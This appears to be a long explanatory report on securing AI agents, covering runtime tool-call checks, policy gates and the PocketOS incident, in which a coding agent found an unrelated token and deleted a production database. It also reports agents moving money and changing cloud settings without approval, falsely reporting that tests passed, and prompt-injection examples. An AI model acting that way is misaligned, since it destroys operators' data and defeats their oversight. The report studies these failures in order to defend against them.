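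Other new controls set an agent's access according to its level of risk. At Ignite, Microsoft moved a continuously updated risk rating for agents into preview, along with controls that can restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without locking out the employee. In October it had introduced Guardian Agents, which monitor the agents a company uses, and controls that can require human approval for risky actions. *What Microsoft's Guardian Agents mean for your AI agents* (Owen, 2026) takes these details from a TechCrunch report and notes that the report gave no pricing or availability. Human approval could prevent a double payment, but only if the approver checks whether the invoice has already been paid.

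### Defender's check before a tool call

For agents built in Copilot Studio, an organisation can have an outside service check every tool call before it runs. The service can be Defender, another supplier's product or something the organisation builds itself. The check runs only for agents that use "generative orchestration", in which a model chooses the tools as it goes. Copilot Studio skips it for older agents that follow fixed conversation flows.

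When the model proposes a tool call, Copilot Studio pauses and sends the service a description of it. According to Microsoft, the description includes:

- the user's latest prompt and recent chat messages
- the outputs of tools the agent has already used
- the identities of the agent and the user, and whatever triggered the agent
- the proposed tool, the inputs for it, and the model's stated reason for choosing it

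The service replies with a decision to allow or block the call. In a sample request that Microsoft provides for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent's proposed email goes to the customer's address, which an earlier tool returned, but also blind-copies a stranger. In the sample reply, the service blocks the call and cites the blind-copied address as the reason. A service could detect the problem by comparing the recipients with the earlier tool's output.

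This check has far more of the relevant information than a DLP rule that reads only the call. It has the user's request, which is good evidence of the task, and some of the agent's history. It may still lack the state of the system that the agent is about to change. For the second payment of INV-2291, the main parts of the request might look like this, in simplified form:

```
userMessage:          "Pay the invoices due this week"
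previousToolOutputs:  list_unpaid_invoices: INV-2291 is open
                      create_payment: error, connection lost
toolDefinition:       create_payment
inputValues:          Harrow Print Ltd, 4180.00 GBP, INV-2291
```

A cautious service might detect that an earlier payment call ended in an error, but it couldn't tell from the request whether the money left the account. The request would look the same if the first payment had failed, in which case the agent would be right to retry. The list of unpaid invoices doesn't help, because the agent fetched it before the first payment. To tell the two cases apart, the service would have to query the bank or the ledger, which an organisation could arrange if it built its own service.

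The checking service would also have to be quick, because Copilot Studio allows one second for a reply and by default lets the tool call go ahead if none arrives. Security engineers call this failing open. An administrator can choose to block the call instead, which is called failing closed, but then an outage of the checking service also stops the agent from using its tools.

The documentation is inconsistent about whether that choice applies to late replies. Microsoft says the setting covers both errors and late replies, but then notes that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. Its instructions for developers also say that the tool runs if no reply arrives, as does the analyst Wes Miller in *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents* (2025). The security company CrowdStrike, whose product uses the same interface, says that the administrator's setting determines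 what happens after a timeout. An organisation that needs the tool to be blocked when a reply is late should test this with a deliberately slow service.

### Agents on employees' computers

Coding agents often run on an employee's own machine with that employee's permissions, where the Copilot Studio check doesn't reach them. Defender has a separate feature for these agents, which was still in preview in mid-2026 and supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. It uses hooks, which are points in an agent's loop where another program can inspect what is happening and intervene. According to Microsoft, Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response for prompt injection.

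Suppose a coding agent fetches a project's documentation from the web, and the page contains hidden instructions to read a file of secret keys and post them to an outside address. Defender can detect the injected text in the tool's response and block the action before the keys leave the machine. An administrator can run the feature in audit mode, which raises alerts without blocking anything. Microsoft recommends starting in this mode to see how accurate the detections are.

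At Ignite, Microsoft said it was extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows (*Ignite 2026*, 2026). It also announced DLP for local agents. In *Information security and compliance*, Hoitingh advises security chiefs to decide "which data types must never leave through a prompt or tool call". If Microsoft's DLP works this way, it will inspect tool calls that DLP previously couldn't, but it will still look for sensitive data inside them.

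### Harm with no attack to detect

Even a perfect prompt injection scanner would let the double payment through, because the user's request, the invoice and the error message are all genuine.

In a Microsoft article, Defender's researchers demonstrate the Copilot Studio check with three examples, all involving an attacker who wants information. An outsider hides instructions in an email to a finance agent, an insider plants instructions in a shared document, and a stranger probes a public chatbot to learn what tools it has. Defender blocks the finance agent when it tries to search its knowledge base for material unrelated to the invoice.

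The agent in the finance example could also make a mistake without an attacker. A supplier sends an invoice and, a week later, sends it again as a reminder. The agent creates a record for each email. Neither email contains a hidden instruction, and the agent's job is to turn invoice emails into records, so a check for signs of manipulation would have no basis for flagging the second record.

Microsoft describes the check's purpose more broadly, as stopping "malicious or unintended actions". The check could plausibly catch some honest mistakes, because an email to an unfamiliar address looks odd whether an attacker or a misreading put the address there. But Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* says Defender blocks a tool call when it judges a prompt "suspicious", and the prompts behind many mistakes are not suspicious.

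Scanning for attacks can still prevent some harm that DLP would miss. If an invoice contained an injected instruction to pay a new account, the resulting payment might contain nothing that a DLP rule would block, but an injection scanner could detect the instruction. Scanning becomes a problem if an organisation takes a clean scan as evidence that an action is safe.

### What other suppliers check

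CrowdStrike's AI Detection and Response (AIDR) can replace Defender in Copilot Studio. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, AIDR receives the same description of each tool call but analyses only the tool's name and inputs. It logs the user's latest message and the conversation history but does not use them in its decision. CrowdStrike says this is because the user has already submitted the prompt to the model by the time Copilot Studio requests a decision.

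This makes AIDR much like a DLP rule that can read tool calls, so it has the same difficulty with the two payments of INV-2291. It does not take into account the user's request, which might have shown that Okafor only wanted to know the cost of cancelling.

AIDR's integration with Copilot Studio has two other limits that an administrator could easily overlook. It doesn't scan what a tool returns, because Copilot Studio requests a check only before the tool runs. It also can't alter a call, because Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block. If an administrator writes a rule to mask card numbers, AIDR reports the match but lets the call through with the numbers intact.

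Zenity, which specialises in securing agents, checks their actions through its own integration with Copilot Studio. It says it monitors every tool call and addresses attempts to exfiltrate data, direct and indirect prompt injection, and the mishandling of secrets such as passwords. Checking for these threats is useful, but an agent can delete the wrong volume when none of them is present.

Palo Alto Networks connects its Prisma AIRS product to the same interface. *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* lists more threats, including malicious code, impersonation and "tool misuse" as well as leaks and prompt injection. Tool misuse could in principle include an agent's unintentional mistakes. A buyer could usefully ask for a demonstration with a duplicate payment, since recognising one requires information about earlier payments that the interface may not supply.

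Bedrock Data, a data security company, has moved DLP somewhat closer to considering the agent's task. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Bedrock Data launches Agent DLP to police AI agents* that an updated version of the company's Agent DLP, launched in November 2026, infers what the user intends and compares the agent's behaviour with the organisation's policy. It follows sensitive data through the whole task and can mask the data or block an action. That could catch an agent that reads customer records for one purpose and then uses them for another, even if no single step looks like a leak. The premature deletion of a storage volume is harder to catch, because the agent may never read the data it destroys.

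## Recorded incidents and the threat model they call for

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the storage volume that held the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customers. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no outsider received a customer record. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree about most of the events but not about who was at fault.

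### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of a system where developers try out changes before making them in production, the version that customers use. In Crane's account, this is what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.
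3. It needed an API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew that it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent one deletion request. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
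6. The volume also contained its own backups, which disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Apart from the token, the request was essentially one line:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

That line doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model asked to explain a past action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

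Crane also writes that the agent broke every safety rule in its instructions. The agent's answer quotes an instruction never to guess, which the agent admitted breaking, and a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule does not literally cover deleting a volume through a cloud provider's API, although a careful engineer would have seen that the reason for it applied. Crane's broader point that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" still seems right, because no wording in the prompt could have reduced what the token permitted.

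Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but admits that the process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the widest access. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented this deletion. But the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where they work, not which operations they permit. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, even a token limited to the production environment might have let the agent delete the production volume.

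### What DLP would have seen

Suppose PocketOS had run DLP software on the developer's computer that could read everything the agent sent. It would have found a request to Railway, the company's own cloud provider, containing a token and a volume identifier. A rule against leaking credentials might have matched the token, but Railway had issued that token, and legitimate requests to its API contain tokens too. The deletion took place on Railway's servers, so no reservations or customer names crossed the network for the software to recognise.

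The content, channel and recipient were therefore all normal. The call was harmful because the volume was in live use and contained its own backups, and because the task did not require deleting anything.

Before the agent started, a DLP scan of stored files for credentials might have found the token, and somebody might have removed it. But PocketOS believed the token could only change domains, so an alert about it might not have seemed urgent.

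### How much data PocketOS lost

Published accounts conflict on this. When Crane wrote, the latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers arrived at rental firms on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the database.

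Railway did recover the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway keeps offsite disaster backups regardless of a customer's own settings. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

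Several later accounts describe a lasting loss. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a commentary from a security advisory firm, mentions significant remaining gaps a week after the recovery. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* at the end of May that some recent data was permanently lost. These accounts match what Crane knew on the first weekend and seem not to reflect the recovery.

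Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reconciles the two versions by reporting that PocketOS worked from the three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also credits Railway with helping to recover the data. The lasting harm was therefore probably the outage and the emergency work at PocketOS and its customers, not the loss of three months of records.

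PocketOS was lucky, though. Eleven days before the deletion, another Railway customer had lost a database volume. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that volumes deleted through the API were lost immediately and permanently, while those deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to API deletions, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

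### A transfer, a configuration change and a message

The review by Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, includes a case in which an agent moved money. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one particular cryptocurrency position. According to the user's public bug report, the agent wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly the entire available balance, from the user's spot wallet to a futures wallet on the same exchange. (USDT is a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar.) Both wallets belonged to the user, so a rule that allowed payments only to approved recipients would have let the transfer through. The user had not approved the transfer, and money in a futures wallet can be at risk from leveraged trades.

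Another Claude Code user reported that the agent had created a new Google Cloud project and set up billing for it without explicit authorisation. What triggered this is unclear, so the report is little help in explaining why agents change settings. Halamish and Tokarev relay a press report of a more serious case at Amazon, in which an internal coding agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment while troubleshooting. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in a service that analyses cloud costs.

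An agent's message can do harm when a person acts on it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an incident at Meta that the outlet first covered in March 2026. A software engineer followed an agent's advice and exposed sensitive user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. ITPro attributes the incident to human error, which is fair because the engineer acted on the advice. But bad advice may not contain any sensitive data, so DLP might have had nothing to detect until the exposure began. Even then, a rule about outside recipients would not have applied, because the data was exposed to Meta's own staff.

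### Cyera's count of incidents

Individual cases can't show whether agents more often leak data or cause other damage, so Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and community forums. They identified 344 verified cases relevant to enterprises, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

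They also sorted cases by impact:

| Impact | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or privilege escalation | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Damage: deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Damage: disruption of a service or physical system | 30 |
| Damage: silent integrity failure | 23 |
| Damage: financial harm | 19 |
| **Total** | **218** |

The four kinds of damage add up to 137 cases, about six times the number of exposures. Silent integrity failures go unnoticed at first, such as when an agent presents invented records as real or reports that tests passed when the code was broken. Financial harm includes trading losses and runaway bills. In one case, an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend.

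The total of 218 matches neither the 344 verified cases nor the 188 with direct harm, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They also describe three separate incidents that each ended in a $47,000 bill, so they may have counted one incident more than once.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the first round of cleaning, selecting and grouping, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They report no error rate for either stage. Some of the sorting is debatable. The USDT transfer and the new Google Cloud project both appear under weak access control, although each was an unauthorised action with a real effect. The disruptions include robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers, a failure that has little to do with an accounts agent.

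The sample has a more basic problem, which is that it contains only what somebody made public. Developers readily post about an agent that wiped their hard drive. A company that finds a leaked password can change it and tell nobody, and Halamish and Tokarev themselves think that exposures and weak access controls are heavily underreported. The true ratio of damage to exposure could be far below six to one. (Duplicate payments probably go unreported too, since a supplier can simply refund them.)

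Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the wider use of coding agents, which is plausible. But without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell from these figures whether each agent became more or less likely to cause harm. Cyera also sells DLP and security for AI agents, so it benefits if customers see a large and growing problem.

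Even if half of the damage cases were duplicates or mistakes, the rest would still outnumber the recorded exposures by three to one. The count is good evidence that agents cause many kinds of harm without disclosing anything, but it is not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

### Four causes of a harmful action

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, what could harm it, and what the source of the harm is able to do. For DLP, the thing to protect is a sensitive record, and the danger is that someone sends or takes it. When agents can act, the organisation also has to protect its money, stored data and settings, and the accuracy of what it tells people. The harm can start in four ways, which the accounts agent from the earlier examples can illustrate:

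| Cause | How the agent comes to make a wrong payment | Who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | It loses a confirmation and pays INV-2291 again | Nobody |
| Injected text | An invoice contains an instruction to pay a new account | Whoever planted the text |
| A user misuses the agent | An employee tells it to pay a fictitious supplier | The employee |
| Another agent | An agent that reads invoices passes on the wrong amount | Often nobody |

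In all four cases, the accounting system receives a well-formed request with a valid token. Stricter token checks would not help, because the agent is entitled to use the token. Scanning for prompt injection addresses only one of the four causes, and vetting employees addresses another. The AI Incident Database classifies the PocketOS deletion as unintentional, which puts it in the first row.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model, has separate tests for misbehaviour in realistic work environments, prompt injection, harmful requests to the model when it works as an agent, and unintended communication with other agents. These roughly correspond to the causes above. Separate tests make sense because a model that ignores injected instructions may still misread an invoice.

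The causes can also combine. A mistaken agent may pass a false statement to a second agent, which treats it as an instruction and requests a payment. The accounting system that receives the request cannot trace where the error began. A control that must identify the cause before stopping a payment will therefore miss some cases that a check of the payment itself would catch.

The PocketOS incident also shows that an agent's blast radius, meaning everything its actions or credentials can damage, depends on every credential it can reach, so a threat model should cover all of them. Nobody gave the agent the domain token for its task, but it found the token in a file it could read. A list of the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would not have included the production database.

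The deletion took nine seconds, so an alert to a security analyst would almost certainly have come too late to stop it, though it would have been useful for starting the recovery. The threat model also can't assume that the agent will follow its instructions. Guillaume Ross, an expert quoted by IANS, compares them to telling an employee never to do something, which makes the act less likely but not impossible.

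### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes one form of this problem, a fault on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The system's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. The directory also contained the file of customers' bills.

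Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Here too the damage was to integrity, and nobody learned anything secret.

Hardy's compiler was a deputy, acting for the user but with authority of its own. It could not specify whose authority it was using to open each file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

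An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy in almost exactly this sense, because the attacker supplies the account number and the agent supplies the authority to pay. The same is true when an employee gets an agent to do something the employee could not do directly. The PocketOS incident fits less well because the agent itself picked the volume and found the authority to delete it.

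A common recommendation is that an agent should never have more permissions than the user it represents. Halamish and Tokarev call breaking this rule one of the most dangerous mistakes in enterprise deployments. The rule would have stopped Hardy's user. It probably would not have protected PocketOS, because the token belonged to the company and whoever managed its Railway account could presumably delete volumes. It also does not stop an injected invoice from redirecting a payment if the user who assigned the task is allowed to pay suppliers.

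Permissions therefore need to fit the task as well as the person. A capability for one staging volume would have let the agent work there without being able to delete the production volume. But capabilities need to be stored carefully. The domain token worked for anyone or anything that found it, and PocketOS had left it in a readable file.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

Security teams already have a model for insider threats, which covers employees and contractors who misuse legitimate access or make serious mistakes with it. IANS describes AI agents as "ultra-fast insiders", and *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) also classes them as insiders because they can act with legitimate credentials and improvise.

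Comparing agents to insiders is useful because it directs attention away from the network's edge. An organisation worried about insiders limits what each person can do alone, keeps records that the person can't alter, and requires a second person for sensitive operations. All of these measures make sense for agents too.

But much of an insider programme depends on people having motives. A company can deter an employee with the prospect of dismissal or prosecution, and it can look for grievances or money troubles. None of this applies to an agent that is trying to finish its task. Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. This generalisation comes from a company explaining an embarrassing incident, and plenty of people have also made a mistake worse while trying to hide it. Still, an agent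 that retries automatically can repeat an error faster than a person would.

Ordinary behaviour is also harder to define for an agent than for an employee. An accountant who starts deleting storage volumes is obviously doing something unusual, but a general-purpose coding agent might delete files in one task and change network settings in the next, both at a user's request.

### A new risk or old excessive access?

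Security specialists disagree about whether agents create a new risk. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent in production is "a new kind of identity, one that thinks rather than executes". On this view, existing controls were designed for people, who understand the situation, or for programs, which do only what their developers wrote. Agents fit neither category because they choose their own steps and may choose badly.

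The opposing view is that companies have given software too much access for years and agents have merely exposed the problem. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. IANS blames the PocketOS deletion on human design choices, namely excessive privileges, fragile backups and a single credential that could reach both the data and the backups. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro it was "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy", which blames both the access controls and the agent's autonomy. Computing reported that many people on X suggested user error was just as much to blame.

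The old-access view explains much of the PocketOS incident. If the token had been narrower, Railway's system would have refused the request even if the agent had made the same bad guess. Separate backups would have made the outage much shorter. A careless person or a faulty script could have caused the same loss with the same token.

The token's excessive permission only partly explains the deletion. A script for changing domains would not have responded to a credential problem by searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete a volume. The permission was harmless while only a person or program changing domains used the token. Such unused permissions are more dangerous with agents, which may find them and use them for a purpose nobody expected.

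The duplicate payment is harder to attribute to excessive access. An accounts agent must be able to pay suppliers, and restricting its access cannot prevent a second payment of INV-2291 while allowing the first, unless the permission depends on whether the invoice is still open. Duplicate payments are an old problem in accounting, since people also pay bills twice, but least privilege alone does not solve it.

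The two sides recommend much the same first steps. Rose recommends giving the "new kind of identity" a separate account, minimal permissions, a baseline of normal behaviour and an audit trail, all of which security teams already use for people and software. The disagreement matters more after those steps. If excessive access were the only problem, a company could stop once it had limited what every token can access. The double payment suggests that it would still need to check individual actions.

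### How often current models exceed their task

The model in the PocketOS incident is no longer current, and newer models do better on at least one relevant test. OpenAI built the test after an incident in August 2026 or earlier, when, according to Schuett, it accidentally intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

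Anthropic's figure covers a narrower kind of overreach, in which its Mythos 5.1 model launched subagents (agents that handle part of a task) with permission checks turned off. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, gives the rate as under 0.01%.

The three rates are not comparable. OpenAI designed its test to elicit overstepping, so the 48% does not mean GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in nearly half of its ordinary work. Anthropic's figure covers one behaviour and excludes, for example, a model using a token it was never meant to have. Both companies also measured their own models.

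If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 such trials, for example, the rate could be up to about 1%.

Small rates also add up across a large organisation. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each complete 40 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 includes an unauthorised action. That makes four such actions a day. Most might be trivial, but a single unauthorised action deleted the PocketOS database.

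None of these rates would include the second payment of INV-2291, which an agent can make without exceeding its authority.

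## Checking each action before it runs

To stop the second payment of INV-2291, a check has to know that the first payment went through, and it has to run before the money moves again. A policy gate can meet both conditions. It is software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action, and it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an operation with its arguments, such as a refund with an order number and an amount.
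2. The gate compares the proposal with a policy and looks up any records the policy refers to.
3. If the gate allows the operation, a separate program called the executor carries it out. The executor holds the credentials and runs only what the gate has approved.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate design with a machine-checked proof, defines the decision precisely:

*allow = (some permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred)*

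The gate works this out from the proposed call, the history of earlier calls and the current state of the environment. A trusted program reads that state directly from the system concerned, so the gate doesn't rely on what the agent reports. These inputs are much more relevant to whether an action is harmful than the content, channel and recipient that DLP checks. The gate still doesn't take the user's task into account unless the policy includes it.

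The proof shows that the gate never allows a call that breaks the policy. But the gate protects the organisation only if the state information is accurate and every consequential call passes through it. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file and used it to delete a volume, so a gate would have helped only if the deletion request had to pass through it. In practice, preventing the agent from bypassing the gate means keeping credentials where the agent can't read them and restricting which network addresses it can reach.

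The gate also needs protection from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents. In all four, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so someone who took over the text processing might be able to disable the file controls.

### A policy for a refund agent

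Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. A short policy might be:

```
operation: issue_refund(order, amount, pay_to)

permit   if the order belongs to the customer on this ticket
require  order.status = "returned"
require  order.refunded + amount <= order.paid
ask      if pay_to is not the card that paid for the order
deny     everything else
```

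"Ask" means that the gate holds the refund until a person decides. The gate reads the order's status and totals from the shop's database. Here are three calls, all for orders that belong to the right customer:

| Call | What the gate finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund("A-5107", 60.00, "card-2204")` | Returned, £60 paid, nothing refunded, original card | Allow |
| The same call four minutes later | £60 already refunded, and 60 + 60 is more than 60 | Deny |
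| `issue_refund("A-5112", 45.00, "acct-9071")` | Returned, £45 paid, nothing refunded, but a new account | Ask |

The gate gives the two identical calls different verdicts because the order record changed between them. A DLP rule that checks only the call could not do this. The third call might result from an injected instruction, or the customer might have closed the old card, and the policy doesn't determine which.

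This policy can still let a duplicate refund through. If the agent refunds £30 for one of two items on a £60 order, loses the confirmation and tries again, the refunds total exactly £60 and the second one passes. To prevent this, the shop could make the tool require a return number and allow only one refund per return. The check and the refund also need to happen in a single database transaction. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could request the same refund at almost the same moment, and both requests would pass because neither refund had been recorded yet.

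Some mistakes satisfy every rule. If a customer returned a coat to exchange it for a larger size and the agent misread the email as a refund request, the gate would allow the refund because the recipient, card and amount would all be correct.

### Typed operations and free-form commands

A refund is easy to judge because the tool has a fixed name and three arguments with known meanings. An agent that can run shell commands is harder to control because it can achieve the same effect with many different commands. The gate has to determine what each command would do before it can apply any rule.

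Jing's gate avoids this by accepting structured requests, each with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. In tests, 22.2% of attacks submitted in this form succeeded, compared with 43.6% of attacks on a simpler gate that read command text. This is weak evidence for typed operations because only 18 of the attacks could be written in the structured form, while the simpler gate's figure covers 117.

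Agents that operate a web browser have a similar problem. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because a click does different things on different pages. They describe a research system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where posting a comment looks different from deleting a project.

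The gate can't tell from types alone whether an operation is safe, as the `delete_volume` example showed. If one of the agent's typed tools is `run_command(text)`, the gate must once again interpret free-form text.

### Approving the exact content, once

Things can change between approval and execution. Suppose the gate approves a clean-up script and the agent then edits the script. If the approval covers only the script's name or stated purpose, the executor will run code that the gate never checked.

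An early version of Jing had this flaw. It verified the description of the operation but not the file that would run. In an end-to-end test, two of seven altered operations deleted a decoy file. The corrected gate records a hash of the file at approval, and the executor recomputes it just before running the file. With this check, the gate blocked 90.3% of attempts to tamper with approvals, up from 61.3%.

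An approval should also expire after one use, so that an agent can't reuse it to repeat the operation. A version of Jing's gate that allowed reuse blocked 77.8% of such attempts, while the version with single-use approvals blocked all of them. Single-use approvals alone would not prevent the double payment, because an agent that retries can request a new one.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to payments. In one test, a payment's fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was within the permitted limit, but the gate required a fresh approval because the change made it a different payment from the one approved.

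Permission can also change after a plan is approved. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 operations in which somebody's authority had since lapsed, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version of the gate that checked authority again just before execution rejected all 112, while one that relied on the authority at the start of the session rejected none.

### Privilege rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task, because an agent's task changes from one request to the next. The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software enforces the policy by blocking all other calls.

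In the Progent paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice requests in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the language model proposes a wider policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, finds that the new policy would allow more than the old one, and Progent holds the new policy for approval. Later the agent reads an email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

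On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Every proposal to widen a policy was approved during the test, so the result did not depend on human reviewers rejecting unsafe ones. The initial policies alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the share to 2.5%.

Progent assumes an honest user, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Progent's rules also check only the tool's name and arguments, so both payments of INV-2291 would satisfy the same rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand.

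*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a more general rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. Developers can program their own checks, so a rule could look up an invoice in the ledger and stop a duplicate payment, but only if someone had anticipated that problem.

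In one study, hand-written rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. A person should probably review such rules for hazards they miss.

### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, is meant to prevent injected text from changing what the agent does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but has no tools.

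For the request "Pay the invoices due this week", the plan might be to fetch the invoices, extract the payee, account and amount from each, and make the payments. The privileged model writes these steps without seeing an invoice. The quarantined model then reads the invoices and fills in the values. An injected instruction can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value, such as the account number.

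CaMeL tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before a payment, a policy can check the tag on the account number and block the payment if the number came from an invoice rather than the supplier register. Unlike Biba's low-water mark, this lets the agent read an invoice and still make payments.

A policy can still be too strict. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted material. An accounts agent under that rule could make almost no payments, since the amounts come from suppliers' invoices.

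CaMeL may also allow a mistaken action, because its threat model addresses prompt injection and treats the user's request as trusted. If the privileged model turns that request into the wrong plan, CaMeL will carry it out. If a payment's confirmation is lost and the agent pays again, every value in the second call has the same trusted source as in the first, so CaMeL may allow the duplicate.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a check that could catch some of these mistakes. Their system examines every possible path through the plan before any tool runs. For example, a company could require that no plan deletes a volume until a verification step has run. If a plan left that step out, the system would return the offending path to the privileged model for repair. The system can confirm that the plan includes verification, but not that the copy is intact. It also rejects some safe plans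 because it simplifies loops to keep the analysis manageable.

### A second model as judge

A language model can assess things that are hard to put in a rule, such as whether an action seems excessive for the request. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines a language-model judge with 170 fixed rules, and aims to catch accidental damage as well as attacks. The rules run first. The judge is optional and receives only the calls that the rules classify as ambiguous.

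If AgentTrust can't reach the judge, it sends ambiguous calls for review. But when a call matches no rule and contains no risky pattern, AgentTrust allows it by default. The rules mostly cover shell commands, cloud services and credentials, so a duplicate `create_payment` would probably match none of them and never reach the judge. An administrator can change the default to review, but this causes many more interruptions.

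Yang reports 95.0% correct verdicts on 300 test scenarios, a figure that measures the rules but not the judge. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, 96.7% of verdicts were correct, but Yang had added rules after seeing where earlier ones failed on that set.

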